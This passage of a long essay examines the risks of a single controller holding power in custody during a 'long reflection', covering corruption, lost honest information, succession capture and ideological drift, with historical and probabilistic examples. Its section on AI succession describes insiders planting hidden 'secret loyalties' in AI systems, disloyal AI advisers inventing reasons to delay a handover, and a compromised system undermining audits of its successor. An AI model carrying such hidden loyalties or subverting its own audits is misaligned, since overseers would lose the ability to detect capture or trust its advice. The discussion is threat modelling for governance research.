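Experiments like these last hours or days. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), by the economists Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci, studies Italian mayors over years in office. Mayors who keep winning may be more popular or more skilled, so a simple comparison of long-serving and short-serving mayors could mislead. The economists instead compared towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the sitting mayor narrowly lost, since these towns should otherwise be much alike. They also used the introduction of a two-term limit, which gave mayors already in office the chance of an extra term.

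Longer tenure for mayors led to worse results when towns auctioned public works contracts. Fewer firms bid, and the town got a smaller discount on the price. Local firms won more often, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. The two economists who studied the auctions think the most likely explanation is that mayors and a few favoured bidders gradually learn to collude. Time in office can therefore do harm even if the mayor's personality doesn't change, because it takes time to build the relationships that make favours safe.

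These mayors still answered to voters, courts, rival parties and the national government. A controller with decisive power might face none of these checks, so its behaviour could deteriorate further. However, it would have less need for some kinds of corruption, such as taking bribes from builders, because it would already control the world's resources. The study supports the claim that long tenure can create corrupt relationships, but it does not show how often that would happen to a controller.

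A custody of 1,000 years would last about 200 mayoral terms, but nobody can estimate its harm by multiplying the harm from one term by 200, because nobody knows whether the harm from each extra term grows, shrinks or stops. Louis XIV had one of the longest reigns on record, and he ruled for 72 years. If controllers no longer had to die, their psychology after 300 years would be outside human experience. Experiments identify pressures that may act on a controller, and studies of officials show that some of these pressures persist for years, but neither can give a hazard rate for centuries of unchecked rule.

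Laboratory leaders also give up power easily when the experiment ends, with no need to fear revenge, prosecution or the loss of their homes. A controller might fear all three, and every abuse it commits would give it more to fear.

### How a controller loses honest information

A controller could go wrong without becoming selfish if nobody tells it the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a dictator has to punish people, the more reason they have to praise him. Since both supporters and enemies praise him, he can't tell them apart. This makes him less secure, and he may respond with more surveillance and punishment, which makes the praise even less reliable. He can also try to buy loyalty, but people who want the payments have a reason to feign it too.

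A controller who sincerely invites criticism may still hear little of it. A tyrant looking for enemies would also invite people to speak freely, so the public can't be sure the invitation is sincere. Many would stay silent because misjudging it could be very dangerous.

Timur Kuran, another economist, explained how silence can mislead everyone in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before joining it. Suppose ten officials all privately believe the reflection is complete. One will say so regardless, another will say so if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second official needs to see two others speak first. The first official speaks alone, and nobody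 joins. The controller sees opposition from one official instead of all ten, although their private beliefs are the same.

Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part. The same mechanism would make it much harder for the controller to recognise a result, because agreement that custody should continue might only mean that everyone is waiting for somebody else to object. Kuran also argued that people who never hear an objection in public may eventually stop thinking of it in private. By then, even a secret ballot would not show what they would have believed after an open debate.

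AI could remove some of these obstacles. A controller that monitored private conversations would depend less on public statements, though people who knew about the monitoring would watch their words in private too. MacAskill considers a more extreme possibility, in which a dictator designs the population to endorse the regime. The dictator would no longer have to worry about hidden opposition, but the population's approval would be no evidence of whether the regime was any good, because people had been designed to approve.

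He also argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to justify their views when others disagree. A dictator does not face this pressure and can avoid opposing views entirely. AI advisers could provide excellent counterarguments, but only if the controller wanted them and kept listening. An unopposed ruler who ignores a strong argument does not risk losing office, as an elected politician might, and can replace the adviser who made it.

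*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that war, trade and the need to survive have historically punished false beliefs, and that a reflection that restricted growth and competition would weaken these checks. Ideas that spread because they are enjoyable, or because people suffer for disagreeing with them, would then have an advantage over true ones. The essay's example is Japan, which shut out much of the world for centuries without, to the author's knowledge, making any great intellectual advance.

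One objection is that winning a war doesn't make anyone right about ethics. The author replies that practical work trains people to reason carefully, and that some moral questions depend on facts about what makes lives go well. This defence of competition as a guide to morality is fairly speculative, but the argument is stronger for a controller's factual beliefs. A king who believed his generals' flattery could lose his kingdom, while a controller without rivals might wrongly believe for centuries that the public is content, because no defeat would reveal the mistake.

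### Why the controller may never finish

A controller that would rather delay handing over power can influence the result of the reflection without censoring anyone. It can fund philosophers who find new problems, appoint the people who decide what counts as agreement, and order another review whenever the last one recommends the hand-over. Each of these decisions might look like intellectual caution.

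This is easier because waiting loses so little. On Ord's estimate, another ten years would lose only one part in 500 million of humanity's potential. Almost any remaining doubt could justify that delay, and so could a small private benefit, if the controller was looking for an excuse. The controller could make the same argument at every later review.

A modest bias could therefore do a lot of damage, even if the controller never decides to stay forever. Suppose the reflection has reached its result, the controller reviews whether it has done so every ten years, and custody has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. If an impartial controller has a 50% chance of recognising the result at each review, it has a 91% chance of reaching the hand-over before custody fails. If self-interest reduces the chance of recognising the result to 5% at each review, the chance of reaching the hand-over falls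 to 49%.

A controller may even think it has a duty to stay in power. MacAskill observes that people in power might think it morally reckless not to lock in their values. Liberal and fascist governments, for example, would each fear handing the future to the other. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to stay, because they could enjoy power for far longer, and AI advisers could tell them how to keep it. Rulers might also think staying is safer than exposing themselves to a successor or a palace coup.

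The people doing the reflecting might not want to stop. Stocker suggests that they could defend the society that supports them, much as Aristotle defended the slavery on which his own society depended. He also wonders whether the project might become an end in itself, asking "why would we ever want to stop?" if people really could do philosophy together for 10,000 years.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson argues that if ending the reflection requires consensus, the people most attached to it could veto its end. If 20 groups each have a veto, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to end the reflection, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 12%. Giving the decision to a single controller would leave only one veto, but the controller would have the most to lose from ending the reflection.

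Readers debated Hanson's argument in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum. One reader accepted that an endless reflection was a worrying possibility, but preferred it to extinction through AI or to severe value drift among emulated human minds under economic pressure. Hanson replied that he would rather have an unconstrained "age of em", his name for a society of such emulations, than an eternal long reflection. They disagree partly about what is valuable, so evidence about how controllers behave would not settle the debate.

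The same critic thought Hanson had underestimated how comfortable people are with stability, since most of human history was nearly static by modern standards. That point makes a long reflection seem more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that the reflection would not end, because people who adapt easily to a static world have less reason to leave it.

Another participant proposed a more flexible version, in which society would have to keep seeking the truth but would ban only changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle. This would allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and so reduce the pressure towards a static culture. Someone replied that if a change counts as reversible however hard it is to reverse, it is unclear whether anything short of total extinction is irreversible. Somebody must therefore draw the line, and under custody that would be the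 controller. None of these replies explains what would make a comfortable controller stop.

### The Roman dictatorship

In an emergency, a consul, one of the Roman Republic's two annual heads of state, could appoint a dictator at the Senate's request. The dictator had a specific task, such as fighting a war or holding elections, and served for at most six months. According to Livy's partly legendary account, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army, and resigned on the sixteenth day. Dictators generally gave up their power on time for about three centuries, until the Romans stopped appointing them after 202 BC.

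Sulla revived the office of dictator in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. He held it with no time limit, to write laws and settle the republic's constitution. He had large numbers of his opponents killed, changed the constitution as he wished, and then, to general surprise, stepped down. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, and was later appointed for ten years and finally for life. Suetonius reports a hostile story that Caesar called Sulla politically illiterate for resigning. Senators murdered Caesar in 44 BC, within weeks of his appointment for life.

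The early dictators were more constrained than Caesar, though not necessarily better people. Their power expired at a fixed deadline, and everyone could see whether the enemy army had left. Their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign, and the other magistrates stayed in office. Sulla and Caesar, by contrast, had armies that were loyal to them personally and had already defeated their rivals.

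A controller with loyal AI systems would be in a position more like Sulla's than Cincinnatus's. Its task would also be more like Sulla's, because working out what is valuable has no obvious end point that outsiders can check. Sulla's resignation shows that someone with that much power can still give it up. But he also set an example of how to seize the office, and less than forty years later Julius Caesar followed it and did not resign.

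## Capture of the position by successors and insiders

A controller that never became corrupt would still have to pass on its position, unless it lived as long as the reflection lasted. If each ruler holds power for 25 years, 1,000 years of custody need about 40 successions, and each one could bring in somebody who does not share the founder's purpose. Suppose that this happens with probability q each time, and that a captured position stays captured. The chance that the line keeps its purpose through n successions is then:

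(1 − q)^n

This is the constant-hazard calculation with successions in place of years. If q, the chance that a given succession goes bad, is 2%, the chance of getting through 40 successions without a bad one is 45%. If q is 5%, that chance falls to 13%. To raise it to 90%, q would have to be about 0.26%, or one bad succession in 380.

| Length of each reign | Successions in 1,000 years | q = 1% | q = 2% | q = 5% |
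| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 25 years | 40 | 67% | 45% | 13% |
| 50 years | 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 100 years | 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |

Longer reigns look better here partly because q is the same in every row. In practice, people might fight harder for a position that falls vacant once a century, and each ruler would have longer to become corrupt.

A captured line might also recover. If a captured position had a 2% chance of returning to its original purpose at each succession, a line with a q of 2% would have a 60% chance of serving that purpose after 1,000 years, instead of 45%. But the people who capture a position usually get to choose its next holder, and they might already have sent off the starships before anyone better took over.

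### The crown-prince problem

A careful founder would want to choose and train a successor. The political scientist John Herz pointed out in 1952 that this creates a danger, which he called the crown-prince problem. A named heir takes power when the ruler dies, and so has a motive to hasten the ruler's death. The position also attracts allies, which makes a coup easier.

Naming no successor is also dangerous, as Kokkonen and Sundell explain in *Delivering Stability* (2014). Officials stay loyal partly because they expect future rewards, and an ageing ruler without an heir can't promise that the regime will outlive him. Everyone prepares for a struggle at his death, and somebody may decide to strike first. Montesquieu observed that contenders have far more reason to seek the throne if they expect the winner to imprison or kill the losers. Even someone without ambition may then have to compete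 to stay safe.

Mao Zedong went through several heirs, and the one who succeeded him soon lost power. Liu Shaoqi was purged in the Cultural Revolution and died in detention in 1969. That year the party constitution named Lin Biao as Mao's successor, but Lin died in a plane crash two years later while fleeing China after an alleged plot against Mao. Hua Guofeng inherited the leadership in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had displaced him as the most powerful figure.

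When power is held in custody, an heir might also move against the controller early out of conviction. A deputy who believes that the controller is ignoring a finished reflection has a respectable reason to remove it, and an ambitious deputy would give the same reason. A controller that feared this might choose a weak heir, who would depend on the officials around him.

### What inheritance rules achieved

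In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everybody knows who comes next, so there is less to fight over. And because a son is much younger than his father, he has time to wait.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by a small elite choosing from a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's eldest brother inherits before any son. They counted a monarch as overthrown if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

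| Succession rule | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, so the researchers also compared periods within the same state, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between states. Under primogeniture, a monarch's risk of overthrow at any given time was 66% lower than under election. Under agnatic seniority, the risk was about 2.6 times as high as under election, which suggests that an heir close to the ruler's age is more dangerous than having no clear heir.

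They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to be overthrown as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence because a usurper has little reason to give the throne to his victim's son, so overthrow itself makes a son's succession less likely. The researchers acknowledge this kind of problem.

The two researchers later wrote a book on the subject with a third author. In OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), the third author describes the deaths of kings as times of insecurity that ended only when a new monarch was firmly on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that their sample of 27 monarchies had fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer dynasties under primogeniture.

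Primogeniture protected the throne, but it meant that states stopped trying to find a good heir. Rousseau remarked that people had preferred the risk of being ruled by children, monsters or imbeciles to arguing over the choice of good kings. In the early centuries, foreign enemies removed monarchs more often in states with primogeniture, perhaps because some heirs were poor commanders. The rule became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years.

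That was a reasonable trade-off for a kingdom, which mainly needed to avoid civil war. It is much worse for custody, which fails if the heir doesn't want to step down. If reigns lasted as long as they did under primogeniture, there would be about 46 successions in 1,000 years. If careful selection could keep q at 2%, the line would have a 39% chance of keeping its purpose. If birth alone chose the heirs and one in ten did not share the purpose, the chance would fall to 0.8%.

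Venice tried another solution, electing old men. According to *Alternation through Death*, doges held office for life but were elected at an average age of 68, while European kings of the period took the throne at an average of 33. Rivals could expect a vacancy soon, and Venice had few coups over several centuries. An elderly controller would likewise tempt fewer people to plot. But if each controller lasted ten years, a thousand-year reflection would need about 100 successions to go well.

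### How contests favour people who want power

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. According to figures Kokkonen and Sundell cite, most leaders' departures from office broke the regime's own rules, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of these irregular removals. Insiders therefore accounted for more than a third of all departures. A controller without foreign rivals may well face the most danger from its own staff.

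An insider who removes a ruler has shown a willingness to take risks for power, and people with that willingness are the most likely to replace the ruler. Suppose one of 50 candidates would abandon the purpose of custody. If all are equally likely to win, q, the chance that a succession installs that candidate, is 2%. If that candidate is also a power-seeker and so is three times as likely to win as each of the others, q rises to 5.8% with the same candidates, and the chance that the purpose survives 40 successions falls from 45% to 9%.

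The person with the best arguments may not win a succession struggle. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) discusses his book on the struggles after Stalin and Mao, which disputes the conventional account and argues that personal prestige, manipulation and coercion were central. If he is right, a future guardian of the long reflection might win the position through influence over the security forces, regardless of the guardian's views on the reflection.

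Some insiders can take control without a coup. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. Lenin soon warned in a letter that Stalin had gathered enormous power, and then urged his colleagues to remove Stalin from the post. They kept him, and over the next few years officials who owed him their careers helped him defeat his rivals.

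This also shows why a council is less safe than it looks. If each seat on a nine-member council had an independent 2% chance of being in the wrong hands, the chance that five or more were would be less than one in a million. But that figure doesn't hold if the chief of the inspectorate recommends every candidate, as in the earlier example, because the nine choices are then not independent.

### How errors build up when rulers choose sincerely

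Rulers can also misjudge heirs even when no one is competing for the succession. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, supervised much of Juan Carlos's education and named him his successor in 1969. Juan Carlos swore loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Franco's mistake was good for Spain, but a benign ruler could be just as wrong about an heir.

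Small mistakes in choosing successors may do more damage over time, because each ruler compares candidates with himself and not with the founder. Suppose each ruler's values are a point on a line, with the founder at zero, and the position counts as captured if the ruler is more than one unit away. Each ruler sincerely looks for an heir who shares his values, but misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 40 successions, the standard deviation of the ruler's position on the line is 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63, and there is an 11% chance that the ruler is beyond the limit.

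The figure stays fairly low because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. They would not cancel if they mostly went one way, which is likely if power-hungry candidates try to appear selfless. If each choice also moves the line of successors 0.03 units towards such people, these shifts add up to 1.2 units after 40 successions, and the chance that the line is beyond the limit rises to 62%.

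Nobody would be likely to notice this in time. The movement of 0.03 is less than a third of the ordinary error in a single choice, and it would take more than 40 successions for it to stand out statistically from chance. The errors would stop accumulating if every ruler could compare the candidates directly with the founder. A dead founder leaves only records, which later rulers have to interpret. (An AI copy of the founder might do better.)

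### Caplan and Sandberg on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), he called succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian states. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his case that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed control after the old ruler had gone. Stalin died in 1953, for example, and Khrushchev denounced him in 1956. In China, Deng began market reforms two years after Mao's death.

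Caplan worries about terrible regimes, so he regards anything that would solve their succession problem as a great danger. His evidence also suggests that a good controller's policies might not outlast the controller. Stalin could promote, imprison or kill any official in the country, yet his policies began to change within months of his death. A benign founder who refused to use terror would have fewer ways to constrain the next ruler.

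However, rulers have also changed course without a succession. Lenin brought back private trade in 1921, a few years after the revolution, and Mao welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972. North Korea, by contrast, has passed from father to son twice with no break comparable to Khrushchev's or Deng's. Caplan also gives the outside world an important role. He argues that totalitarian states had to let future leaders learn about freer countries to keep up with them, and that what those leaders learned demoralised them. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests the sight of Western prosperity as one possible reason Stalin's successors lost their nerve.

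A controller of the whole world would have no richer neighbour, so the Soviet and Chinese cases probably overstate how fast its successors would abandon its doctrine. But contests for the position would still favour people who want power, and rulers would still misjudge their heirs.

If succession changes regimes, ending ageing might preserve them. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that an immortal Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Sandberg disagreed. He had fitted a survival model to data on political leaders and found that authoritarian rulers who did not age would stay in power for only about four years longer on average than the current figure of roughly 12. He said that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people they surround themselves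 with.

An average of 16 years in power corresponds to a yearly risk of about 6%, if the risk is constant. At that rate, a ruler has less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview. Caplan's estimate of 80% requires a yearly risk of 0.34%, about 18 times lower.

Stalin may have been much safer than average. Sandberg noted that the risk is high for new dictators and falls once they have eliminated their competitors, and Stalin had eliminated nearly all of his. The average is a poor guide to the few rulers who become almost impossible to remove. We can't determine from the data how long they would last if they didn't age, because every ruler in it was ageing. Still, 80% is a confident guess about one man, and Sandberg's estimate has the advantage of using many rulers.

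Ageing may also matter more now than it used to. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. His possible explanations include that better medicine helps dictators live longer and that they have become better at holding on to power. If either is right, old age could end a larger share of future dictatorships than past ones, and curing ageing would extend dictators' rule by more than four years.

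Caplan and Sandberg could both be right about the past. New rulers may have changed doctrine, as Caplan claims, even if ageing was rarely why the ruler changed. This means ending ageing would not help custody much by itself. If reigns lengthened from 12 years to 16, the number of successions in 1,000 years would fall from about 83 to about 63. With a q of 2%, the line's chance of keeping its purpose would rise only from 19% to 28%.

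Technology might also remove the threat from insiders. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No one near the ruler would want him gone, so Sandberg's estimate, which is based on rulers with human colleagues, would no longer apply.

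### Succession in AI systems

When custody relies on AI, each replacement or retraining of the system is a succession. Retraining counts because it can change how the system behaves, including in situations nobody has tested. Moving an exact copy to new hardware is not a succession, since the copy starts with the same values as the original, though a system's values could also drift while it runs.

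AI successions could be far more frequent than human ones. If engineers retrained the system every year, there would be 1,000 successions in 1,000 years. A 90% chance of avoiding capture in all of them would require a q of about 0.01%, roughly 1/25 of the figure for 40 human successions. Updating the system less often would reduce the opportunities for capture, but it could leave the controller with outdated defenses against new threats.

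Whoever controls the training could capture custody at one of these successions by giving the new AI system a "secret loyalty". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use this term in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the official purpose. The head of an AI company, an employee with enough access, or an outsider who has broken into the developer's systems might instil such a loyalty. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without further human help.

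Human coups are difficult because a general has to recruit other officers, and any of them may refuse or inform the ruler. Someone who puts a secret loyalty into the controller's AI inspectors needs far fewer accomplices, and perhaps none. The inspectors also don't age, so they can wait much longer than any crown prince. In the earlier example, the nine council members could keep their seats and sign every order without knowing that their inspectors now answered to somebody else.

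The captor might never need to use force. If the controller relied on AI advisers to judge whether the reflection had reached a result, disloyal advisers could keep finding reasons for another review. The council would then postpone the handover in good faith, and the captor would keep the benefits of custody.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes what could happen and can't provide a reliable value for q over centuries. A rough calculation shows how much depends on inspection. If somebody tries to insert a secret loyalty at 1% of updates and auditors catch 90% of the attempts, the chance of capture per update is 0.1%. Custody would then have a 96% chance of surviving 40 updates, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

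Even those odds hold only if the auditors remain independent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having AI systems supervise and repeatedly test one another, which could catch many errors in a system whose other parts are sound. But if a disloyal system later helps test its own replacement, the auditors will no longer catch 90% of attempts, and a loyalty they missed in an early update could protect every later one.

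## Ideological drift and how it differs from moral learning

A society could drift into a doctrine its founders would have found absurd even if auditors kept every secret loyalty out of the controller's AI systems and every heir sincerely shared the founders' purpose. The controller could prevent this by forbidding people to change their values, but that would defeat the purpose of custody, because a long reflection is supposed to let people discover which of their values are mistaken.

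The controller therefore has to allow some changes in values and resist others. It is hard to distinguish them by asking whether better reasons or better information caused the change when people disagree about which reasons are better, and a change in values often changes people's judgment of which reasons are better.

It helps to try possible tests on two cases, one of which is Britain's abolition of slavery. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. Within a few years, local groups were sending parliament large numbers of petitions and people were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a while. Activists at home and resistance by enslaved people revived it, and Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Abolition is as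 clear a case of moral progress as any, and Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* calls it the favourite example of philosophers who write about the subject.

The other case is an imaginary slide into a cult. A society begins its reflection by admiring a school of careful philosophers. Its members' grandchildren quote these philosophers instead of arguing. A century later, people see criticism of the school as a sign of bad upbringing, and after two more centuries nobody may teach ethics without swearing an oath to the school. Nobody planned this, and the people who swear the oath believe they are honouring the founders.

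### Four standards for calling a change drift

One could call a change drift if it departs from the founders' values, if the founders would reject it even after learning more, if it leads away from the moral truth, or if a bad process produced it.

| Standard | Abolition of slavery | Slide into a cult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founders' values | Drift, if the founders accepted slavery | Drift |
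| What better-informed founders would endorse | Probably learning | Probably drift, unless the cult's teachings count as information |
| Moral truth | Learning, if slavery is wrong | Drift, if the cult is wrong |
| Quality of the process | Mostly learning | Drift, if critics can't get a hearing |

The founders' values are the easiest standard to apply, since the founders can write them down. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* tentatively suggested that humanity might bind itself to the values of 2026. The reader argued that if almost everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would hate, "some crazy totalizing memeplex" had probably taken over, but conceded that if past civilisations had followed this rule, they would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands. The rule works better as a warning than as a veto. A society that comes to approve of what its founders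 found monstrous should have to explain why, as the abolitionists could have explained their views to anyone.

Asking what the founders would endorse if they knew more allows for abolition, but it is unclear what they would need to know. John Newton captained slave ships and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He looked back on it with horror only late in life, once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton had seen the ships, so ignorance of the conditions on board can't explain his earlier views. To be better informed in the relevant sense, he would also need to have heard the movement's arguments or lived through whatever else changed his mind.

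The more experiences we include in being "better informed", the more easily a cult's values can pass as moral learning. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists, who regard their conversion as an insight. If being fully informed means having read everything, the founders would have read this novel and the cult's scriptures, and either could have converted them.

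Carlsmith discusses a possible filter, which he credits to Carl Shulman. We could distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speech by an orator who can convince people of anything. But this filter would also cast doubt on people's attachment to whichever town they were born in, which seems innocent. And a dangerous idea might pass the filter because it persuades people through its particular content.

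Judging both cases by moral truth would give the right verdict by definition, but a controller can't consult moral truth, which is why the reflection is needed. Another reader of Dai's post illustrated the problem with the task of finding an enormous number's prime factors. After a century of computing, you have found only 2 and 7. Someone then tells you another factor, which you confirm by division. Later, the same person hypnotises you into believing that the full answer is 2 × 2, and you thank them for the information.

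A third reader objected that the answer to a factorisation problem doesn't depend on anyone's method, whereas on some views of ethics the right answer is whatever the right kind of reflection produces. The example has another weakness as a model for custody, because anybody could expose the hypnotist by multiplying 2 by 2, but there is no such check for a moral doctrine.

That leaves the quality of the process. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) observe that an architect who improves a design by luck, through random changes, has not made progress in designing it. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes further and defines moral progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain kinds of regression, without first identifying particular improvements. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, sees nothing inherently objectionable about identifying such improvements. He has a point, because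 we need some clear cases to tell which processes to trust. Open debate and petitions look like good methods partly because they helped to end slavery.

A process also isn't good just because it feels good to the people in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user thinks about the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully, and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. This may be reasonable for sorting chat transcripts, but a contented cult member would also meet these criteria.

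Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret "experiments in living". After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, for example, freed people contested the terms of their work, which shaped how their societies understood freedom. Outsiders can check whether a group meets Anderson's condition. A slave society fails it however thoughtful its slaveholders are, and so does a cult that ignores the people it harms.

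Abolition doesn't pass the process test perfectly, because luck played a part. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances in which the British campaign began. A summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours says that no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery had existed anywhere before then. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements. But an accident can give people a reason to listen to an argument without making the argument worse, and the case against slavery still persuades people who have no stake in the politics of the 1780s.

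None of these standards is enough by itself. When most people call a change in values an improvement, they probably mean that it moves closer to moral truth, but a controller can examine only the process that produced the change. A large departure from the founders' values is a reason to examine that process more carefully.

### How a doctrine changes without anyone planning it

A doctrine can move a long way in steps that each look reasonable. If every generation would accept any doctrine within one unit of its own, and each generation moves half a unit in the same direction, then after ten generations the doctrine will be five units from where it started. Every generation would approve of what its children believed, but the founders would reject the doctrine of the third generation and every one after it.

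People can also use small steps deliberately. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to agree with the user on what had happened in an event and then ask for the reasons behind the user's moral rating of it. The chatbot was to offer a few considerations and invite a "minor adjustment", without ever telling the user to raise or lower the rating, and then begin another round. Someone had chosen the direction of persuasion in this experiment, but a society can drift steadily in one direction without anyone choosing it if some ideas spread more easily than others.

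Over a long reflection, even a small advantage is enough for an idea to spread to almost everyone. Suppose 1% of people hold an idea, and the ratio of believers to non-believers grows by 1% a year. Half the population will hold the idea after about 460 years, and 99% after about 920. If the advantage comes from evidence, this is moral learning. But it could also come from the idea being pleasant to believe, or from believers shunning everyone else. If evidence gives a true idea an advantage of 0.5% a year, and a rival idea has an advantage of 1.5% because it is more pleasant to believe, the rival will replace the true idea on roughly the same timetable.

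The EA Forum essay that compared the long reflection to a great stagnation is mainly about this kind of selection. It argues that people in a society without growth can gain only at each other's expense, so they put their effort into political manoeuvring. They use moral arguments to claim resources, having already decided that they deserve more. A ban on lying wouldn't prevent this, because a doctrine can spread through people who avoid research that might lose them friends, or who repeat an analysis until it gives an acceptable answer.

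MacAskill has suggested free migration as a partial check, because people's choices about where to live are some evidence of which societies are better. The essay replies that a society could be pleasant because it lives off others. For example, a society that had no children and relied on immigrants from one that did would look like the better of the two, although it couldn't exist alone. MacAskill also wants to stop any one country from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest, possibly by limiting its population, but such a limit could close the most attractive destinations to migrants.

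The essay assumes that a long reflection would severely restrict growth, but Ord has since said that he would restrict only radical technologies and choices. Its argument is weaker against his version. It may also rely too much on competition, which rewards whatever wins. States that competed fiercely in war and trade still kept slaves for thousands of years.

Hanson has a different worry about the loss of competition. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares systems that renew themselves with systems that decay. Biospheres and industries with many firms tend to keep innovating. Individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to rot, and innovation slows in industries that a few companies dominate. Older firms, for example, grow more slowly, although they don't seem to die at a higher rate.

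Software is the clearest example of how this happens. Programmers add features haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change takes more work, until it is easier to write a new system from scratch. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, which is why the emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified. Hanson asks, without answering, which kind of system a world government would be. He also asks whether keeping such a government very simple and modular, with few dependencies, would be enough.

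Rot makes a system harder to change, so it could preserve the mistakes that drift has already made, even though it might seem to protect against drift. A doctrine with ten principles has 45 pairs that could come to depend on each other, and one with 100 has 4,950. If schools, careers and laws all assume that waiting is noble, people who want to correct that belief have to rebuild all three. However, Hanson's evidence consists of analogies, and he doesn't claim to know which of them fits.

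### Random drift and biased drift

Small errors in choosing heirs did far more damage when they mostly went one way, and the same applies to a whole society's doctrine. Suppose the doctrine moves each year by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the yearly moves are independent, their variances add up, so after t years the standard deviation of the doctrine's position is:

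σ × √t

The typical distance therefore grows only tenfold when the time grows a hundredfold. If every move also includes a small bias, μ, in the same direction, the bias alone carries the doctrine a distance of:

μ × t

The bias overtakes the random movement after (σ/μ)² years, where σ is the standard deviation of the random yearly move and μ is the yearly bias. In the table, σ is 0.02 units and μ is 0.001 units. One unit is the distance at which the founders would no longer recognise the doctrine as theirs.

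| Years | Typical distance from random moves | Distance from the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 |

The bias is only a twentieth of the typical yearly move, but it takes the doctrine to the founders' limit in 1,000 years. Selection among ideas is therefore more dangerous than random changes in fashion, which may push the doctrine one way in one century and another way in the next.

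Outside pressure can limit both random movement and bias. If something pulls the doctrine back each year by 1% of its distance from a fixed point, the random movement never spreads beyond a standard deviation of about 0.14 units, and the bias shifts the average position by only 0.1 units. Rival societies, practical failures or regular contact with the founders' arguments could provide such a pull. A controller that removed every rival would therefore remove one source of this pull. However, rivals pull a doctrine towards whatever helps societies compete, which may differ from the moral truth.

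Moral learning also has a direction, so a society steadily discovering its errors would produce the same straight line as one steadily being drawn into a cult. The measurements could show that something was pushing the doctrine, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Whether people would notice a trap in time

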